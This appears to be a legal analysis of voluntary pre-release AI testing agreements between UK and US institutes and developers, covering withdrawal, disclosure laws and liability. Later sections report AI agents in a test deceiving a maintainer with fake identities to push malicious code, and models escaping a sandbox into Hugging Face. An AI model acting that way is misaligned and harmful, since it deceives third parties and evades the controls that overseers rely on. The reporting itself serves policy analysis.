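A contract needs an exit clause because a party that stops performing without a right to leave may owe damages. When a contract lacks one, English judges sometimes supply it. In *Martin-Baker Aircraft v Canadian Flight Equipment* (1955), for example, a judge let a manufacturer end an open-ended sales agreement on twelve months' notice. Judges are less willing to do this when a contract has a fixed term, since the parties have already chosen when it ends.

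Nobody owes damages for leaving a document that is not legally binding, so the British and Australian governments could omit exit clauses without obliging themselves or the companies to stay. The parties to the Australian document also ruled out any commitment to "future arrangements", so Anthropic would not be breaking even a non-binding promise if it never signed a testing agreement there.

The memorandum between the UK government and Google DeepMind will "remain active for 36 months", until about December 2028. Because the memorandum is non-binding, the term only indicates how long each side expects to cooperate, whereas in a contract it would normally oblige Google to keep its promises for the full period. AISI can plan its hiring around the term, and a company that left in 2027 would have to explain why. When the term ends, both sides can let the memorandum lapse without announcing a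 withdrawal.

A memorandum with no end date does not expire. DSIT's memorandum with Anthropic was still in force in September 2026, when Anthropic was withholding a model from AISI. An unexpired memorandum is therefore poor evidence that testing is going on.

The unpublished access agreements may be stricter. For example, if OpenAI had a contract with AISI that required thirty days' notice before withdrawing, it would have to keep its other promises during that period. That would help AISI only if one of those promises covered a model due for release in that time.

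### Leaving without withdrawing

A developer withdraws formally by telling the government that the partnership is over. This is the clearest way to leave and the most damaging to the developer, because it invites press coverage and offends officials whose help the company may need later.

A company gives up less by declining to submit a particular model than by withdrawing from the agreement. It can keep working with the institute on research, remain a signatory to the memorandum and share the next model if it likes. A notice clause wouldn't prevent this. AISI would need a promise covering every new model above a stated level of capability, and none of the published texts contains one.

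A developer can also withdraw in effect by handing over the model too late, or with too little access, for a useful test. It might send the model three days before release, limit the number of questions, or provide only the version customers will get, with its safeguards in place. This kind of withdrawal is the hardest to detect, because both sides can truthfully tell the public that the institute tested the model. To prevent it, an agreement would have to specify how many days the institute has, which version it receives, and what help the company's engineers must give.

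### A refusal two weeks before release

Suppose Google DeepMind tells AISI in March 2027 that it will release a new Gemini model in two weeks without sharing it first. The memorandum would have 21 months left, and the company would be breaking its promise of priority technical access. AISI could not sue over that promise, and a judge would be reluctant to order access even under a binding contract.

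AISI's staff would probably check the access agreement first, if there is one. If Google DeepMind had agreed to supply every new flagship model, AISI could at least point out that the company was in breach, which would matter somewhat to two organisations that expect to deal with each other again.

AISI might do better to ask for a shorter test. Its lightest tests take a few days, so it could still check the model for one or two dangerous abilities, but its most thorough tests need several weeks. Google DeepMind might accept a short test if it was mainly worried about delay, but would be less likely to if it feared a leak or if the US government had asked it to wait.

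The technology secretary could then call the company's chief executive. Ministers also deal with Google on other matters, such as data centres and regulation, but they could not safely threaten its public contracts, because procurement law limits their reasons for rejecting a bidder and the memorandum rules out any disadvantage from taking part.

AISI might also ask CAISI for its results, if CAISI had tested the model. CAISI would probably need Google's permission to share them, and Google could refuse that too.

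Publicity is another option, at least after launch, when the model's existence is no longer secret. The British government has generally avoided it. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI early access to their latest models. Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on such access, for commercial and security reasons. But AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged in September that the institute lacked access to an Anthropic model.

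Once Google DeepMind released the model, AISI could buy access like any other customer. But it would then be testing a version with safeguards, and criminals could be using the model at the same time. If the company sold the model only to approved partners, AISI could not buy access this way.

### Which models have developers held back?

At a summit in Britain in November 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that AI companies and governments would work together to test new models before release. No detailed terms of the deal appear to be public, and within months the two sides were describing it differently. China Daily relayed a Financial Times report from February 2024 in which people close to the companies noted that AISI's tests did not legally oblige them to change or delay a product. They also wanted AISI to work faster. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, replied that companies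 had "agreed that governments should test their models before they are released".

Later in 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, summarised a Politico investigation in its newsletter. Politico had found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta failed to share models with AISI before release, and that only Google DeepMind had done so. Anthropic had recently launched Claude 3, then the most powerful publicly available model. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico that companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction and that Meta's main relationship was with the US institute.

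Politico may have missed some early access, because companies and officials rarely discuss tests of unreleased models. Access did improve that year. According to *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024), AISI had tested 16 models by November, including one from OpenAI, though some of the 16 could already have been on sale.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Pro without publishing details of its safety testing. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). The letter came from PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of more powerful AI. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *60 U.K. lawmakers accuse Google of breaking AI safety pledge*, noted that the press had by then confirmed that AISI did not have the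 model before its release.

A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company was fulfilling its public commitments and that its models undergo checks by AISI and others, "and Gemini 2.5 is no exception". Both accounts are correct if AISI received the model after the launch. The company would then have had the model tested, but too late for AISI to warn anyone before the public started using it. Google DeepMind did give AISI early access to its next major model, Gemini 3, according to the MP who questioned Narayan in January.

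Anthropic's refusal in September 2026 attracted more attention. On 1 September it launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, for approved partners only. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had given the model to comparable American organisations but not to AISI (The Next Web, *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). The newspaper called this the first time a company had kept a major model from AISI before launch, but Gemini 2.5 Pro appears to be an earlier case. IT Pro called it a first for Anthropic's models in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), which seems inconsistent with the reports about Claude 3.

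Anthropic did not explain the decision directly, but wrote in its launch announcement that it was working with the US government to expand access to domestic and international partners "as quickly as possible". The reason was probably a request that Politico reported on 24 September, in which the Office of the National Cyber Director asked Anthropic and OpenAI to wait for a US review. According to Stan, a senior official said the aim was to secure American systems first, and that this had been US policy "with every new frontier model".

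That policy had not always excluded AISI. A British government spokesperson pointed out the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September. US officials may have reviewed Astra first, or applied the policy less consistently than the official suggested.

On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly reported that AISI would not get to test these models either, but neither company confirmed it. The evidence that OpenAI complied with the White House's request is therefore weaker than the evidence that Anthropic did.

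Anthropic still accepted some outside scrutiny. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that the week the Mythos 5.1 story broke, the company promised "wide-ranging access" to an institute that had reviewed security incidents at OpenAI. It had also just given the European Union's cybersecurity agency the older Mythos 5, after months of talks.

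Critics drew different lessons from the episode. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute that depends on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing compulsory. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, called it "unserious" for Britain to keep basing its AI strategy on AISI for more than another two years. He expected Washington to treat its lead in AI as a security asset.

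The White House dropped its request in October, so McBride's forecast looked too pessimistic in the short run. In *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026), Narayan, the British minister who had lobbied for the change, was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but added that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". A compulsory British testing law would not fully solve this problem, because an American company could respond by delaying its launch in Britain.

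The American record looks better for developers. No source reports that any of the five companies with CAISI agreements has refused to give it a model, and NIST counted more than 40 completed evaluations by May 2026. That figure is good evidence of regular cooperation, but it doesn't show how often developers refused, because NIST has not published how many models CAISI requested. NIST also wrote that developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, which implies that CAISI sometimes receives only versions with full safeguards.

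### When the government changes the terms

Governments have changed these arrangements more openly than companies have. By May 2026, CAISI had renegotiated its memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and President Trump's AI action plan. The timing of access appears unchanged. In 2024 the US institute expected to see each company's major new models before and after release, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI, Anthropic To Share AI Models With US Government*, and NIST described the 2026 agreements similarly.

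The purpose of the agreements changed from safety research in 2024 to national security and competition with other countries in NIST's 2026 announcement. The institute was still testing models, although Axios had expected it to turn from safety towards speeding up AI development. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, reportedly lost his job as the institute's director after four days, and Chris Fall replaced him.

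"Renegotiated" implies that OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to the new terms, and neither is known to have objected. They may not have had much choice, because if the 2024 memoranda were not binding, CAISI could have stopped using them at any time and offered new terms or none.

Britain made the change with less paperwork. When the government renamed AISI, ministers said the institute would not focus on freedom of speech. The memorandum with Anthropic, published at the same time, describes joint research on "capabilities and security risks". The new name would not have cancelled any older access agreement, but the new purpose could give a developer a reason to reconsider one.

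If a government that had tested models to advise developers began using the tests to develop its own hacking tools, a developer with a non-binding memorandum could refuse to supply the next model. It could also offer less access, for instance by letting officials question the model over the internet but not copy it.

Neither step would protect a model that the government already had. The developer would need a binding limit on its use, such as an NDA that allows testers to use the model only to evaluate its risks. Even without an NDA, English law restricts officials' use of confidential information for purposes other than the one for which they received it. Developers would therefore be wise to state the purpose of testing in the confidentiality terms.

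A developer may also go along with a change while objecting to it. OpenAI did this in June 2026, when the administration went from testing GPT-5.6 to asking for a limited release. According to Axios, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that OpenAI had made clear to the government that this was "not our preferred long term model".

OpenAI had just seen the export control directive against Anthropic. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* suggests the directive may be only the start of a move to treat AI development as a security matter. Two weeks after issuing the directive, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. It did not lift the restrictions on Fable 5 until July. An American developer can leave its agreement with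 CAISI whenever the terms allow, but it remains under the jurisdiction of the department that houses CAISI.

AISI has no comparable power over American companies. If it changed the purpose of its tests in a way that Anthropic disliked, Anthropic could stop sharing models, and it would mainly risk its reputation and its relations with the British government.

### What survives an exit

A developer that leaves can stop sharing new models, but it cannot take back what officials have already learned. Its main protection is that duties of confidence normally continue. An NDA may limit them to a set number of years, often with no limit for trade secrets. The duty that English law imposes without a contract lasts as long as the information stays confidential, so it may protect a model's weights for years but stops covering a launch date on launch day.

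None of the four published memoranda covers the return or deletion of models. A developer's needs depend on how the institute used the model. If testers reached it over the internet, the company can close their accounts, leaving the government with logs and the model's answers. If officials had a copy on their own computers, they would have to erase the weights and any backups, and the company would want written confirmation. If the model had run on a classified network, the company might have to trust the government's assurance that it had been deleted, because the company's engineers could not inspect the machines without security clearances.

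A developer could not expect the government to erase everything. US agencies may destroy official records only under rules that the National Archives has approved, and British departments must preserve records of lasting value. It is also a crime in Britain to destroy a record to avoid releasing it after someone has requested it under the Freedom of Information Act. A well-drafted agreement would therefore require officials to delete the model but let them keep their test reports. Data protection law would still apply to any personal data, which the government may keep only as long as it needs it.

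Officials can normally keep using their findings inside government unless a contract restricts this. In April 2026 AISI published a test of an early version of Mythos, the first model to finish AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a computer network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 five months later, AISI could still assume the new model was probably at least as capable. Such estimates go out of date quickly and cannot reveal a new kind of weakness.

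The right to publish is less certain, because the company may have negotiated a review or a veto that outlasts the agreement. AISI published findings about Mythos 5 in October 2026, the month after Anthropic withheld the model's successor. Mythos 5 had tried to submit malicious code to a real software project and used fake identities to influence its maintainer, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026). The White House had dropped its request by the time AISI published, so the case does not show whether AISI would have published during a lasting break with the company.

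## Can a voluntary promise create liability in other ways?

A developer that breaks a voluntary testing promise can face legal action, though usually over what it told other people about the testing. Laws against deceiving customers and investors apply to any company that describes its tests in public, whether or not it signed anything binding. Unlike estoppel and legitimate expectation, these laws protect people who had no part in the memorandum. California also requires large developers to publish how they use outside evaluators, and New York will do the same from January 2027. No public case under any of these laws appears to involve a developer's claim of government testing.

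### Deceiving customers

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. According to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, deception means a material representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. "Material" means likely to affect what people buy or how they use it. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

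If OpenAI advertised that CAISI tests all its models before release, then released one that CAISI had never seen, the claim would be false, and the FTC would mainly have to show that it mattered to customers. Small developers told Fortune that buyers might come to prefer "government-approved" models, in which case the claim would matter to them.

A statement can also mislead without being false. Google DeepMind gave an assurance that AISI had checked Gemini 2.5. Many readers would have assumed that the checks came before the launch, but they apparently came after it. If a company put a similar sentence in an advertisement, the FTC could argue that the company had left out the most important fact.

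A promise in a memorandum is harder to use as a basis for liability, because the company made it to a government and not to its customers. However, MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises* reports that the FTC tells companies that sell access to models to keep their commitments to customers "regardless of how or where the commitment was made". A developer that had publicised its memorandum to win business would find it hard to argue that the promise did not concern its customers. But if it had repeated only that it "may" expand its work with AISI, it would have said almost nothing that could prove false.

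The closest precedent concerns privacy. Under the Safe Harbor scheme, American companies could voluntarily certify to the Commerce Department that they met European privacy standards. In January 2014, twelve companies settled FTC charges that they had claimed to hold current certifications after letting them lapse. A company that advertised a CAISI agreement it had already left could face much the same charge.

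The FTC has become more selective about AI cases. It cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews, and JD Supra's *FTC Reverses Rytr Consent Order Amid Push for Federal AI Standards* concludes that the agency will now act only on concrete evidence of unfair or deceptive practices. A false claim about testing would still interest the agency. Mondaq's *The FTC enters new chapter in its approach to artificial intelligence* describes a shift towards companies' false claims about their own AI, and Holland & Knight (2026) distinguishes legal theories that might impede innovation from ordinary deception, which the FTC still polices.

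Even a successful case might cost the developer little at first. The FTC can order a company to stop making a claim and seek fines if the company disobeys, but in 2021 the Supreme Court removed the agency's main way of recovering customers' money through the courts. Customers cannot sue under section 5 themselves, but many state consumer laws let them sue, usually if they lost money because of the false claim.

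Britain has a stricter rule on claims of official approval. A business automatically breaks consumer law if it tells consumers that a public body has approved its product when it has not. AISI tests models but does not approve them, so the label "AISI-approved" would be unlawful even on a model that AISI had tested. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking such rules.

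### Misleading investors

The main American rule against securities fraud, Rule 10b-5, covers shares in private companies as well as publicly traded ones. An investor who sues must prove that the company made a false or misleading statement about an important fact, and that it knew this or was reckless about it. The investor must also prove that they relied on the statement when buying or selling, and lost money because of it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can bring its own case without proving reliance or loss.

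A company that says nothing to investors about testing is fairly safe from being sued by them over it. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue under SEC Rule 10b-5(b) over pure silence, but can sue over a half-truth. A developer that had never mentioned AISI to investors could therefore withhold a model from testing without misleading them. But a developer would risk a lawsuit if it told investors "AISI tests our frontier models" when it knew it had just withheld its most powerful one.

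Vague promises are also unlikely to create liability. A federal appeals court ruled in 2017 that Hewlett-Packard's shareholders could not sue over the company's code of ethics after its chief executive violated it, because such codes state aspirations. Courts would probably treat most of the wording in the published memoranda the same way. A statement that CAISI had examined a named model before its release would not get this protection, because it is either true or false.

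The results of a test could expose a developer to more liability than the promise to hold one. In 2018 Google discovered that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data. Its parent company, Alphabet, told investors in its next quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed. Shareholders sued, an appeals court allowed the case to proceed, and Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million to settle it. Suppose AISI privately told a developer that its model could help an attacker shut down a power grid, and the developer then warned investors only that its models "might" one day have dangerous abilities. Its shareholders would have a similar complaint if the finding became public and the share price fell.

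The SEC has punished companies for exaggerating their use of AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 over such claims, though neither case involved safety testing.

### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, comes closest to turning a voluntary promise into a legal duty. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, requires each large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework", a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan must describe the company's approach to "using third parties" to assess those risks and its safeguards. By the time it releases a new frontier model, the company must also publish a summary of how far outside evaluators were involved.

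Neither duty forces a developer to let anyone test a model. A company could comply by writing that it used no outside evaluators. The law does not define "third parties", so a private firm would qualify, as AISI or CAISI would. California adopted further laws in 2026 that set standards for independent audits and assessments of AI, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. These standards may make it easier to tell a serious outside assessment from a superficial one.

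But SB 53 also requires a large developer to comply with its own framework. If Anthropic wrote in its framework that it would give AISI every new frontier model two weeks before release, and then withheld one, California's attorney general could seek a penalty. AISI could not sue over the same promise if it were made in a non-binding memorandum. A developer can avoid this liability by keeping the framework vague or by changing it. It has 30 days to publish a material change and its reasons, so it could drop the promise before disclosing the change.

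SB 53's false-statement rule bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A false claim that AISI had tested a model's ability to help with biological weapons would be a clear breach. The rule applies to small frontier developers too, but SB 53 provides a penalty only for large ones.

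New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that bring the act close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Earlier versions were stricter. The final act omits a requirement for third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%.

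| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same |
| Large developers | More than $500 million in annual revenue | $500 million or more |
| Outside assessment | Describe the approach in a framework; summarise evaluators' involvement in each new model | Same |
| False statements | Banned, with a good-faith exception | Banned |
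| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Who acts | The attorney general only | The attorney general can seek penalties; a new office in the Department of Financial Services monitors compliance and can write rules |

The penalties are small for these companies. A million dollars is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any large developer that SB 53 covers, and a much smaller share of Google's. Both laws also define frontier models by the computing power used in training, so they would not cover a very capable model that needed less. No enforcement action by California's attorney general under SB 53 appears to be public. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

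The legal form of a CAISI agreement matters under SB 53 because the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If xAI's agreement with CAISI were a contract that forbade xAI to mention a test, xAI could leave the test out of its public summary. A non-binding memorandum would not allow this omission, nor would a secrecy agreement with AISI, which is not a federal body. The developer could still redact details to protect its trade secrets or US national security, but it would have to describe what kind of information it had removed and why, as far as it safely could.

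Giving a model to an institute for evaluation does not count as deploying it under SB 53, so a developer can share an unreleased model without having to publish a report on it. Both state laws may also face a federal challenge. In December 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to contest state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and DWT expects these two to be prime targets. JD Supra points out that the order did not itself invalidate any state law.

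### Testing as a condition of sale

A government that buys AI can require testing in the purchase contract, and that requirement is enforceable. If a contract required the supplier to let CAISI test each new version of a model before federal staff used it, and the supplier refused, the government could reject the product or end the contract. The supplier could still sell the model to other customers.

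CAISI took a step in this direction in March 2026 by signing a memorandum with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the federal government. The memorandum supports USAi, a platform through which agencies try out and buy AI tools. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), CAISI will help develop evaluation methods, including guidelines for "pre-deployment assessments". Here the phrase means checks before an agency starts using a system, which may already be on public sale. GSA similarly describes the aim as testing AI systems before agencies use them in real-world settings.

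Neither announcement makes a CAISI test a condition of selling to the government, and the memorandum puts no duty on developers because it is between two agencies. However, GSA could require testing through a contract clause, like the one it proposed that same month on safeguarding AI systems. That clause would apply to every contract in which a company supplies AI to the government or uses AI to do the contracted work, according to Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors*.

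If GSA did require testing, a company that lied about it to get paid could be liable under the False Claims Act. A company that knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. An employee who knows of the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court stressed that the falsehood must matter to the government's decision to pay. An explicit testing condition would help to prove this, but the case would be weaker if officials had paid knowing that the test had not taken place.

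### The European power to demand access

Under article 92 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model whether or not its provider has promised access. It can do so to check that the provider is obeying the law or to investigate serious risks. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could use these powers from 2 August 2026, but no demand for access appears to be public. The power is less useful for unreleased models, because the Act generally does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market.

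### Who answers for harm done during a test?

A test can injure outsiders, who have signed no agreement with the developer or the institute. In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, AI agents took action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions that AISI counted, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to trick a software project's maintainer into accepting malicious code, but a human reviewer refused it.

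AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of discovering the problem and found no resulting real-world harm. Someone who lost nothing would have little to sue for. If the code had gone through, the victims would have had to decide whom to blame, and the published accounts contain evidence against both sides.

AISI controlled the test conditions. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, as was usual in such tests. It had set up some runs wrongly, so the agent treated the task as unsolvable within its limits. It had no system designed to monitor the test in real time. AISI acknowledged that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved.

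The model, made by Anthropic, deceived people without being told to. In October, AISI (2026) published a further investigation into how alignment failures, in which the model did not act as intended, had contributed to the incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined the same behaviour and noted that AISI no longer enables internet access by default.

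No public agreement between a government and a developer appears to allocate liability for an incident like this. A clause in an unpublished access agreement might require Anthropic to reimburse AISI, or the reverse, but it could not stop an injured outsider from suing either of them.

GitHub, the software platform where the agent had created accounts, probably had the simplest claim. It confirmed that some of the agent's actions broke its terms of service. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler suggests that breach of a platform's terms may be the most immediate basis for a legal claim in such cases. American state laws on electronic contracts generally let a program make a contract for the person using it, even if no human read the terms. That suggests GitHub's claim would be against AISI rather than Anthropic. GitHub instead worked with AISI to remove what the agent had left behind and notify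 the users it had contacted.

SB 53 would not have required a report either. It covers incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic damage, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that sharply raises catastrophic risk. An earlier incident had already exposed this gap that July, when OpenAI's models escaped an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explained that the law did not require the company to tell the state. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still thought the law was strong. By September he was calling its narrowness a mistake, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

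### Computer-misuse law

Laws against hacking are poorly suited to testing accidents because they mostly punish people who intend to get into a computer. Under section 1 of Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person must intend to gain access and know that the access is unauthorised. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) identifies a possible gap in the law where someone carelessly or recklessly releases a system that causes damage. Other offences in the Act cover people who are reckless about the damage they do, but a prosecutor must still prove that they knew their act was unauthorised. AISI's staff did not expect the agents to target real people, so a prosecution would probably fail.

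The American equivalent, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, also lets victims sue. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue in *AI Gone Rogue* that a company could be liable if it disabled a model's safeguards while leaving the model connected to outside networks. They rely on a provision covering anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". They compare this to the case of Robert Morris, who was convicted after his self-copying program spread across American computer networks in 1988.

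Cohen and colleagues' argument is strongest on recklessness and weakest on access. Morris released a program that he had designed to enter other people's computers. A tester who expects a model to attack only a simulated network does not intend to enter a real one, even if the set-up is careless. The Act also bars civil claims for the negligent design of software, a bar that would help a developer more than an institute. As Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, no court has yet decided how to judge intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion.

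The AISI incident fits the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act even less well than the OpenAI incident does. Lowenstein Sandler links unauthorised-access laws to the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, in which models got into companies' systems. In AISI's test, the main problem was the deception of people on a public platform. American courts have become reluctant to treat a breach of a website's terms as hacking since the Supreme Court read the Act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021).

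Prosecutors may nevertheless take more interest in such cases. Section 4 of Executive Order 14409 directed the US attorney general to prioritise computer crimes that involve AI, including the use of AI agents to obtain data unlawfully, as Ropes & Gray point out. The order created no new crime. The victims have been forgiving so far, and Hugging Face's chief executive has no plans to sue, according to the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*.

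### Negligence

A victim can claim for negligence without proving intent, but must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused damage of a kind the law recognises.

In the English case *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), boys from a youth detention centre were staying on an island under the supervision of three officers. They escaped at night, allegedly while the officers were asleep, and damaged a yacht moored nearby. The House of Lords held that the officers owed the yacht's owner a duty of care because they controlled the boys and could foresee what they might do if they escaped. AISI likewise controls the models it tests and knows that they can be dangerous, so a court would probably find that it owes a duty of care to people whose property is at risk from the AI agents it tests.

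The victim would then have to show that AISI was careless. AISI could answer that evaluators commonly allowed open internet access, but a judge can find a common practice careless. AISI's own report would be awkward evidence, and AISI would find it harder to defend the same set-up a second time now that the danger is known.

The largest obstacle is that English judges rarely award damages in negligence for purely financial loss. If a hospital's equipment failed because of a test and a patient died, the family could claim, but an online shop that lost a day's sales probably could not. A volunteer who spent a weekend checking their code for hidden changes would also struggle to claim.

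Anthropic might owe outsiders a duty as well, particularly if it knew of a dangerous tendency and failed to warn AISI. Its best defence would be that it had supplied the model to experts who chose the test conditions. If Anthropic and AISI were both at fault, an English court could divide the cost between them in proportion to their responsibility, unless their access agreement had already done so. A claimant might need Anthropic's help to prove the facts because, according to Lowenstein Sandler, AISI had only summaries of the model's reasoning.

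If CAISI had run the test, the victim would have to sue the United States under the Federal Tort Claims Act. The government keeps its immunity for decisions that involve policy judgement, which might include a decision to test models with internet access. It is less likely to be immune for a plain error in carrying out the test, such as connecting the wrong network. It is also immune from claims of deceit, so people tricked by an agent would need another basis for their case.

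### Could skipping or botching a test be negligent?

The same law might apply to a test that never took place. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios missed the weather forecasts and lost their barges in a storm off the American coast. No law required radios and many tugs had none, but the court held the owners liable because a careful owner would have had one. Ropes & Gray warn that voluntary AI frameworks with broad participation tend to "harden into de facto standards of care". If a developer withheld a model from AISI and the model injured someone, that person could cite the usual practice of testing, and the developer's promise to take part, as evidence of what a careful company does. They would still have to prove that the test would have found the danger and that the developer would have fixed it.

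A government that volunteers to test AI models may also take on a duty to test them carefully. In *Indian Towing v. United States* (1955), a barge ran aground after the light in a Coast Guard lighthouse went out. The US Supreme Court held that the Coast Guard had not been obliged to run the lighthouse, but that once sailors relied on the light, it had to take reasonable care to keep it working or warn them that it was out. CAISI faces less risk of this kind of liability because it gives its findings mainly to developers and does not certify that any model is safe. The risk would increase if it began telling hospitals or banks which models they could trust.
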